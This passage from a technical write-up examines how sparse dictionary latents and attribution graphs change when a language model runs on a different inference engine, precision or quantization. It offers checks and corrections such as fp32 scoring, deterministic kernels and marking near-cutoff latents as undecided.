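The error nodes must be recomputed on the target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a transcoder model with error terms behaves identically to the original model only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. They are also specific to the implementation, so combining the target's latents with the reference's error terms would give a model that matches neither implementation.

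### The gradient treats the active set as fixed

The derivative of a TopK code with respect to the scores is

∂z_i/∂a_j = 1 if i = j and latent i is selected, and 0 otherwise

A selected latent's derivative with respect to its own score is 1, whether it leads the next latent by 5 or by 0.000001. Its derivative with respect to a competitor's score is 0, even if a tiny rise in that score would remove it from the selection. Latents just below the cutoff get no attribution because their values are zero. So a researcher can't tell from activation-times-gradient attributions which of the listed latents are close to dropping out.

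Integrated gradients don't solve this problem. They vary the latent's value after TopK selection, so they don't test whether the encoder would have selected a different latent.

Attribution graphs also leave out the competition between latents. In the six-latent example, the edges into "years" would add up to its score of 1.52 and correctly show where that score came from. But "years" was active because "prices" scored only 1.50, and the graph would have no node for "prices" and no edge for the competition. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, likewise starts from the latents with non-zero values.

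The latent that displaces another might even be in a different layer. Zhuo and colleagues recommend a selection rule that multiplies each latent's score by the length of its decoder vectors, pools the latents from all 36 layers, and keeps the 360 with the highest results. A rounding difference in layer 30 could therefore remove a latent in layer 3, although the later layer can't influence the earlier one inside the language model. The rule also lets the number of active latents vary by layer. Layer 36 had 0.9 on average, so one swap could easily leave it with none.

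### A swap between two latents

In a simple example, a dictionary has two latents, k = 1 and no biases. Latent A has decoder vector (1, 0), latent B has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same vectors. The rest of the model is the linear function y = x₁ + 2x₂. The two implementations produce activations that differ by 0.02 in the second coordinate, or about 0.9 percent of the activation's length.

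| | Reference | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | (2.00, 0.99) | (2.00, 1.01) |
| Score of A | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Score of B | 1.992 | 2.008 |
| Contribution of A to y | 2.00 | 0 |
| Contribution of B to y | 0 | 4.42 |
| Contribution of the error term to y | 1.98 | −0.40 |
| Output y | 3.98 | 4.02 |

The output rises by 1 percent, but node B replaces node A in the graph and the error term's contribution changes sign. On the reference, a researcher would conclude that A explains half of the output and that the dictionary misses the rest. On the target, B seems to explain slightly more than the whole output. The latents' share of the summed absolute contributions, which Ameisen and colleagues use to normalize a graph, rises from 50 to 92 percent.

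The usual measures don't detect the change. In both cases, the error vector has length 0.99, so the reconstruction is equally good, and one latent is active. Ablation agrees exactly with the gradient on each implementation because y is linear. Both decompositions are also correct, since their contributions add up to the model's output.

In general, a swap changes the latents' total contribution and the error term by equal and opposite amounts, apart from the small change in the output itself. Here the latents' contribution rises by 2.42 and the error term falls by 2.38.

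With k = 1, swapping the selected latent for another replaces the whole explanation. With k = 32, a single swap would leave the other 31 latents with the same values and nearly the same attributions. But a latent at the cutoff can still be important, because its attribution is its value times a gradient. A latent with a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 4 contributes more than one with a value of 3 and a gradient of 0.2.

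The damage is smaller if A and B play similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues often merge related latents into one "supernode". In one of their graphs, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. If two of them swapped, the merged graph would hardly change. But researchers group latents by hand, and they can only group those that appear in the graph.

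### Pruning adds another cutoff

A full attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers publish a reduced version. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If Â is the resulting matrix, the total influence between nodes over paths of any length is

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

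They rank the nodes by their influence on the output, keep the top nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence, and then prune the edges in a similar way. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary.

This selects nodes by rank, so it can swap nodes even if the active set stays the same. For one of their prompts, the graph has 27 nodes when it keeps 70 percent of the influence, 55 at 80 percent, and 137 at 90 percent. The nodes around the 80 percent cutoff must therefore have only about 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the influence each. With so many values close together, a slight numerical change could easily reorder some of them.

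Other methods also use cutoffs. Edge attribution patching, as described in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), sorts a circuit's edges by attribution and keeps the top k. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes attributions for only the most influential latents, up to 7,500. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops every edge whose weight is below a fixed threshold.

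A swap in the active set can also make two pruned graphs differ by more nodes than were swapped. When a latent disappears, so does every path through it, and the latents that fed it lose influence. Some of those may then fall below the pruning cutoff, even though their values are the same on both implementations.

### Evidence on the stability of attributions

Li provides the most relevant measurements, although they come from interventions on latents, not from a change of engine or precision. When Li altered one latent, most of the change in the next layer's coefficients came from latents entering or leaving the selection. Standard methods omit this part of the change because they build a first-order graph from the latents selected before the intervention.

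This is also a problem for attribution graphs on the reference implementation. If an edge from s to t has a weight of 0.4, removing s should lower the score of t by about 0.4, but the graph doesn't show which latents will be active afterwards. Li's result suggests that small disturbances during transfer can affect a TopK graph mainly by changing which latents are selected. The result can't be used to estimate how often rounding differences would do this, because a rounding error is spread over all coordinates and may be much smaller than Li's interventions.

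Zhuo and colleagues computed a "replacement score" for each graph from TopK transcoders, which is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at an error node. A score of 1 would mean that none of the influence comes from errors. The table gives averages over 100 prompts, all run on the same implementation.

| Selection rule | Active latents per token | Replacement score |
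| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 360 across all layers | 360 | 0.617 |
| Top 10 in each layer | 360 | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK, converted to thresholds | 289 | 0.578 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.589 |

Even with the best rule, 38 percent of the influence starts at error nodes, so swaps could move a lot of influence between latents and errors.

The table also suggests that an average score detects swaps poorly. During training, BatchTopK left 26.98 percent of the variance unexplained, almost the same as the 27.07 percent for the best rule on held-out text. Most of the gap between 0.578 and 0.617 is therefore probably due to the thresholds, which turned off a fifth of the latents. If losing a fifth of the latents lowers the score by about 4 points, replacing 1 percent of them with similar ones would not visibly change it. Swaps can also raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another, as would happen in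 the two-latent example if the implementations were reversed.

Attribution graphs already have errors, which are a useful baseline for judging the effect of a transfer. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed an 18-layer model and compared its response with that of the transcoder version. One layer after the perturbation, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. If a transfer swaps a few percent of the active latents, it may well distort a broad account of a mechanism less than these errors do, but it can still reverse a claim about a particular latent.

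### Do successful interventions rescue a transferred attribution?

The best defence of a transferred graph is that its predictions hold on the target. If a researcher builds a graph on the reference implementation, then suppresses a latent in the target and sees the predicted word become less likely, it's hard to dismiss the graph as an artefact of the reference's rounding.

A successful intervention does show that the latent's direction has the predicted effect in the target model. This result should be expected when only the inference engine changes, because the decoder vector is the same and the model's layers compute nearly the same function. A quantized model computes a different function, so success there is more informative. Someone who only wants to steer the model may need no other evidence.

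But the test doesn't establish that the latent was active. In the two-latent example, subtracting 2 times A's decoder vector from the activation lowers the output by 2.00 on both implementations, even though on the target A is zero and the code attributes the output to B. Ablation would have exposed the problem, since setting A to zero on the target changes nothing.

Researchers often use strong interventions, which make this mistake easier to miss. Ameisen and colleagues typically set latents to the negative of their original values, often several at once, and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. In one case they needed a factor of −5 to see a clear change in the output. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a group of latents matters, but the result would probably be the same if one of them had been swapped out.

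Some predictions are also almost certain to succeed. If a graph has an edge from latent A to latent B, and attention patterns are held fixed, suppressing A lowers B's score nearly by construction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard the later steps as the real test. If A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely, the test is how suppressing A affects C and the word's probability. On 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablation. This is good evidence that graphs contain real information about the model, but Ameisen and colleagues didn't test a graph from one implementation on another.

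An intervention on the target is most convincing when the researcher also records the intermediate latents there. If B is already inactive on the target, suppressing A can't turn it off. The predicted word may still become less likely, because A's influence now passes through another latent or the error term. The output alone would then seem to confirm a path through B, even though B is inactive.

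Successful interventions give even weaker support to claims that a feature was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which features for known names suppress "can't answer" features, and failures of this circuit help explain hallucinations. If a researcher switches on a "can't answer" feature and the model declines to answer, the result confirms what the feature does. But it doesn't show whether the feature was inactive on the original prompt because the model recognized the name or because other latents narrowly outranked it.

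## Checks and corrections for a transferred dictionary

To check whether a dictionary works on another implementation, a researcher can run the reference and target implementations on the same tokens and compare their activations before comparing the latents. A wrong hook or a missing scale factor changes which latents are active, and this can look like severe rounding error to someone who compares only the latents.

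### Run the reference twice

The researcher first saves the token IDs of the test text, including any special start token, and feeds the same IDs to every run. The first two runs use the reference implementation with identical settings, and their activations should match bit for bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports identical results from repeated runs of nearly every model tested on vLLM and Transformers, as long as the GPU type, software versions, quantization kernel, number of GPUs and batch size stayed the same.

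If the two runs differ, other people's requests may have changed the batch size on a shared server, or a kernel may use atomic additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found atomic additions in some kernels that unpack integer-quantized weights. For example, a GPTQ version of Qwen3-8B gave different log-probabilities on repeated runs with one of vLLM's kernels and identical ones with another.

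A third run on the reference, with a different batch size, provides a baseline. If changing the batch size replaces 0.9 percent of the active set and moving to the target replaces 1.0 percent, the move adds little to the noise the dictionary already had. The test prompts should be about as long as the ones the dictionary will be used on. Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting prefill, the pass that processes a whole prompt at once, when prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens.

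The measuring code needs a test too. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) compared a set of activations with itself and got a correlation of exactly 1. Shifting one copy by a single token lowered the correlation to between 0.15 and 0.38. A result in that range is a good reason to check the token alignment before attributing the difference to the engine.

Compressing the saved activations can also distort the comparison, while storing bf16 activations as bf16 loses nothing. When Yeung stored activations in 4 bits with one scale per token, a frozen dictionary's latents correlated with their original values at an average of 0.84 in GPT-2 small and 0.16 at layer 16 of Pythia-1.4B. A few very large coordinates had taken up most of the 4-bit range.

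### Compare activations before latents

For each token, let x be the reference activation and x′ the target activation. Two numbers catch most mistakes:

relative difference = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

scale = (x′ · x) / (x · x)

The scale should be very close to 1. The table lists some patterns and their most likely causes.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| Difference of about 0.1 to 2 percent, scale near 1 | Rounding |
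| Same scale, far from 1, on every token | A missing normalization constant |
| Same number added to all coordinates of a token | Centring on one side only |
| Each coordinate off by its own fixed factor | Folded normalization gains |
| Poor match, but a good one with the neighbouring token | Misaligned tokens |
| Poor match, but a good one with another layer or site | Wrong hook |
| Large difference mainly at the start of the text | A missing start token |

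A difference of a few percent in hidden states isn't necessarily caused by a mistake. Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B on the same type of GPU with different versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The hidden states differed by 1 to 5 percent between versions 11.8 and 12.1, probably because the newer version used different kernels, but were identical between 12.8 and 12.9.

A quantized model's activations should differ from the original model's, which makes a wrong hook harder to spot. The researcher can first run the unquantized weights on the target engine, where any structural mistake will show up. Comparing the runs also separates the effect of the engine from the effect of quantization.

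### Compare the codes

Once the activations match as well as they should, the researcher encodes both sets with the same dictionary code and computes L0, a correlation for each latent, and the swap statistics described earlier. If the target has its own dictionary code, the researcher should also run that code on the reference activations. Any difference from the reference code's output is due to the encoder's arithmetic.

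Yeung took a TopK dictionary with 12,288 latents and k = 32, trained on fp32 activations from GPT-2 small, and applied it to activations from a bf16 run of the model. The activations differed by 1 percent, and the latents' average correlation was 0.998, which gives an idea of what to expect.

Yeung also added random noise to the fp32 activations. With noise of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent, the correlation fell short of 1 by 0.00145, 0.00015 and 0.000015, roughly in proportion to the noise. If the TopK selection rule had no jump, cutting the noise to a tenth would have cut the shortfall to a hundredth, so most of the shortfall probably comes from features swapping in and out of the top k.

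That makes a rough estimate of the swap rate possible. Suppose a latent loses a fraction p of its activations and gains as many elsewhere, all with values near the cutoff τ. If v is the root mean square of its active values, the shortfall is about

1 − c ≈ p τ²/v²

If v is twice τ, the bf16 shortfall of 0.0018 gives a p of about 0.7 percent. This is within the range calculated earlier for dense bf16 models, but the ratio of v to τ is a guess. Yeung's average also leaves out latents active on 0.1 percent of tokens or fewer.

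An average can hide damage to particular latents, so the results should be split by how often each latent is active. Rare latents need a lot of text, because a latent active on 0.1 percent of 100,000 tokens has only 100 activations and would lose just one at a loss rate of 1 percent. For rarer latents, counts of the tokens on which each implementation activates them are more informative than a correlation. Splitting by peak activation value is also useful, because *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* found that weak activation, rather than rarity, made latents fragile.

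Grouping the disagreements by activation norm can separate two kinds of fault. If they occur mostly at very large norms, the dictionary may be receiving first-token activations that were excluded from its training. A fixed error, such as a missing bias, most affects activations with small norms.

| Result | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Swaps almost only near the cutoff | Rounding |
| Latents far above the cutoff drop out | Different expert routing, quantization damage or a remaining mistake |
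| L0 changes under a threshold rule, but the order of the scores doesn't | A common shift or rescaling |
| High correlations, but many activations lost | Changes to weak activations |
| The same few latents account for most losses | A systematic error |

### Compute scores in fp32 and fix the rule for ties

The easiest correction is to convert the activations, encoder weights and biases to fp32 before computing the scores, and to keep the scores in fp32 while ranking them. A fixed rule, such as preferring the latent with the lower index, breaks the few ties that remain. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule when several next tokens have exactly the same score.

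Storing the encoder weights in fp32 takes a modest amount of extra memory. Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary has about 100 million of them, which take up 400 megabytes in fp32 instead of 200. But computing scores in fp32 doesn't remove the rounding already in the activations. It may also select different latents from a reference run that ranked bf16 scores, so both runs should use fp32 scores.

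### Make inference deterministic

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size, so an engine's activations don't depend on how busy it is. An ordinary attention kernel might split 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 for one batch and a different number of parts for another. The kernels in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* fix the size of the parts, so they always split those tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

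Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical. On a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's version, which at the time didn't support mixture-of-experts models and supported tensor parallelism on at most two GPUs.

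LLM-42 avoids most of this cost by checking tokens after generating them:

1. The engine generates a group of tokens with its ordinary fast kernels.
2. A verification pass processes these tokens again in a batch of fixed shape, so the sums have the same order every time.
3. The engine keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the verified one, and generates the rest again.
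4. It overwrites the stored attention keys and values with those from the verification pass.

When one request in 11 needed determinism, Gond and colleagues measured 911 tokens per second with LLM-42, 415 with SGLang's deterministic mode, and 931 without determinism. LLM-42 guarantees repeatable tokens but not repeatable activations from the fast pass. To get repeatable latents, a researcher would have to record activations during the verification pass. This should work because that pass processes the generated tokens anyway, but Gond and colleagues didn't test it.

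None of this makes two engines produce the same results. If one engine always sums in parts of 256 and another in parts of 512, each will reproduce its own results exactly, but the two sets of results will still differ. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same matrix multiplication can give a different result on another GPU or PyTorch version.

Two programs agree exactly only if they add numbers in the same order and round them the same way. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* achieves this for different numbers of GPUs by adding partial results in a fixed binary tree, within and between GPUs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels designed to make pre-training, post-training and inference match bit for bit. Exact matching is practical for a developer who controls all the programs, but someone who downloads a dictionary trained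 on activations from Transformers and runs the model in vLLM would have to rewrite part of Transformers or vLLM.

### Re-estimate the threshold

If a threshold dictionary has the wrong L0 on the target, the researcher can choose a new threshold θ that restores the reference L0. If that L0 was 50, the new θ for a sample of 10,000 target tokens is the 500,000th largest score. For a JumpReLU dictionary, multiplying all the thresholds by the same factor is safer than estimating each one separately, because rare latents provide too few scores to estimate their thresholds well.

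Refitting the threshold to match the original L0 needs only one pass over a sample of text and works well against a shift or rescaling common to all latents. However, L0 then matches by construction, so it can no longer be used to detect faults. A missing normalization constant should be fixed in the activations, because a new threshold would leave the encoder biases out of proportion to them. This correction does not apply to plain TopK, which has no stored threshold.

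### Reuse the reference's active set

Reusing the reference's selected latents on the target removes swaps but requires running both implementations. This is reasonable when both engines run the same weights and the aim is to compare values.

Reusing the reference's active set on a quantized model hides the changes the researcher wants to find. Suppose the cutoff is 1.5 and quantization lowers one latent's score from 3.0 to 0.4 while raising another's from 0.2 to 2.8. With the reference's active set, the first latent still counts as active and the second is left out.

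Copying the values as well as the selection hides even more, but it can help locate damage. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) replaces chosen latents' values in a quantized activation with those from the full-precision model, and keeps the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. If this improves the model's predictions, some of the damage was along those latents' directions. The paper calls this an "oracle intervention" rather than a repair because it needs the full-precision values.

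### Report latents near the cutoff as undecided

A report can classify each latent as active, inactive, or undecided if it is too close to the cutoff. In the comparison on test text, the researcher measures how much the margin of each latent near the cutoff changes between the two implementations, then chooses a width w that covers, for example, 99 percent of the changes. Any latent within w of the cutoff on either side is undecided.

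With w = 0.03 and 78 latents per unit of score, as estimated earlier for a GPT-2 dictionary with k = 128, about 2.3 selected and 2.3 rejected latents per token would be undecided. More than 98 percent of the active set would still be clearly selected. One can recompute a classifier's decision or an attribution with the undecided latents switched on and off, and report it as reliable only if it stays the same.

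This correction doesn't change the model or the dictionary, and it also applies to claims that a latent was absent. It requires the scores of rejected latents, which most saved codes don't include. In this example, saving the top k + 10 instead of the top k would usually be enough. The band accounts only for the kinds of error in the test, so a different GPU or a much longer prompt may need a wider one.

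### Retrain on the target's activations

Training a new dictionary on the target makes the target the new reference, but the old labels may no longer apply, even if the activations hardly changed. Yeung trained pairs of dictionaries on GPT-2 activations and counted a latent as retained if its correlation with some latent in the other dictionary was above 0.9. All the pairs in the table except the last used the same random seed and token order.

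| Change before retraining | Latents retained |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| One value in a million changed by the smallest possible fp32 step | 70.5% |
| Activations rounded to fp16 | 60.6% |
| Model run in bf16 | 51.2% |
| Different random seed | 23.0% |

The frozen dictionary's latents had an average correlation of 0.998 on the same bf16 activations. When the difference is this small, retraining damages existing labels far more than the transfer does. Retraining makes more sense for a heavily quantized model, or when there are no labels to preserve.

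The percentages depend on how strong a correlation the test requires. Lowering the requirement to 0.7 raised the second row from 70.5 to 89.8 percent, so many of the lost latents had shifted rather than vanished. The dictionaries also had little training by current standards. With ten times as much training, agreement between different seeds rose from 23.0 to 42.3 percent.

When no suitable dictionary exists, training one on activations from the serving engine avoids the transfer problem. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes doing this for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire modified a copy of SGLang to save one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes needed about six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

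Much of the work was tracking which token each activation belonged to. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long batch and splits long prompts into chunks, so the code that saved the activations had to reassemble them for each text. Goodfire read the residual stream after the MLP block, once the eight GPUs had combined their partial results. Reading it earlier could have captured only one GPU's partial result.

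Using the same engine doesn't guarantee identical activations. Cankaya found that Kimi K2 Thinking gave different results on repeated runs and traced this to the unpacking of its 4-bit weights. If Goodfire's version of SGLang used a similar kernel, even the null test would show some differences.

### Do prefill and decoding give the same activations?

Goodfire collected activations only from prefill, then used the dictionary to steer the model during decoding, when it generates one token at a time. Steering worked, but it depends mainly on the decoder directions, so its success is only weak evidence that the same latents are active in prefill and decoding.

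In an ordinary engine, prefill and decoding don't match bit for bit. Prefill multiplies a matrix with one row per prompt token, while decoding has one row per request, so the engine chooses different kernels. Attention may also divide the stored tokens differently. Cankaya ranks these differences among the smallest, with those from batch size and tensor parallelism, and below those from number format, attention implementation and GPU type. A dictionary trained on prefill activations should therefore transfer to decoding about as well as it transfers to another batch size, at least in a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2 Thinking, a small difference can also change which experts process a token.

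Batch-invariant kernels can remove the mismatch between prefill and decoding. Thinking Machines Lab designed its attention kernel to process the 1,000th token in the same order whether the previous 999 are already stored or arrive at the same time. Without such kernels, a researcher can run the generated text through prefill before applying the dictionary. This is usually fine for studying a finished answer, though the activations won't be exactly those that produced it. It doesn't work for a monitor that has to read latents during generation.

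### Train the dictionary to keep its ranking

Someone training a new TopK dictionary could also try to make its selection more stable. Huang and colleagues do this with a method called pairwise rank stabilization, which uses pairs of texts with the same meaning. Besides the usual reconstruction loss, each training step includes the following:

1. Average the activations over the tokens of an original text and of its paraphrase, which gives two vectors, x and x′.
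2. Encode x and list its active latents, S.
3. Encode x′ and take the R latents just below the cutoff, ranked k + 1 to k + R. These are the competitors.
4. Combine the competitors' scores into a soft average, B = log((1/R) Σ exp(a_j(x′))).
5. For every latent i in S, add the penalty max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B)). Average these penalties and multiply by a weight λ.

The penalty is zero for a latent active on the original if its score on the paraphrase is at least γ above B. Otherwise, training raises its score relative to the competitors. Huang and colleagues used R = 8, γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.004.

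Suppose R is 2 and the competitors score 1.50 and 1.40, so B is 1.451. A latent in S that scores 1.30 on the paraphrase gets a penalty of 0.161 before weighting. But if the competitor that scores 1.50 is also in S, its penalty is zero because its score is more than 0.01 above B, even though TopK doesn't select it. The loss therefore encourages latents to stay selected but doesn't guarantee it.

The table gives the share of rare latents that stayed active under paraphrase.

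| Dictionary | Standard training | With rank stabilization | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, texts used to choose the settings | 58.5% | 70.7% | +12.3 |
| GPT-2, held-out texts | 46.7% | 55.5% | +8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92.9% | 94.6% | +1.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.7% | 63.9% | −0.8 |

The held-out result is the fairer one for GPT-2, and its reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. But much of the improvement may not be specific to meaning. In a related measure, the share of latents that stayed active rose by 6.5 points on true paraphrases, while its lead over mismatched texts grew by only 1 point. If that lead is a simple difference, the share also rose by about 5.5 points on mismatched texts.

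Huang and colleagues trained for robustness to paraphrase, not numerical error, and there is reason to doubt that the benefit carries over. The share of examples with a margin below 0.01 was 54.0 percent before training and 54.4 percent after. Since the scores are just as crowded at the cutoff, random rounding errors of the same size should cause about as many swaps.

Training directly for wider margins reduced the crowding to 26.8 percent. By the earlier formula, that would cut the swap rate by about 60 percent if the score errors stayed the same. But reconstruction error quadrupled, and the share of latents that were ever active fell from 97 to 73 percent. Applying rank stabilization to activations of the same token from two implementations might be more promising, though there would be less of a pattern to learn from random rounding errors than from a consistent difference between engines.
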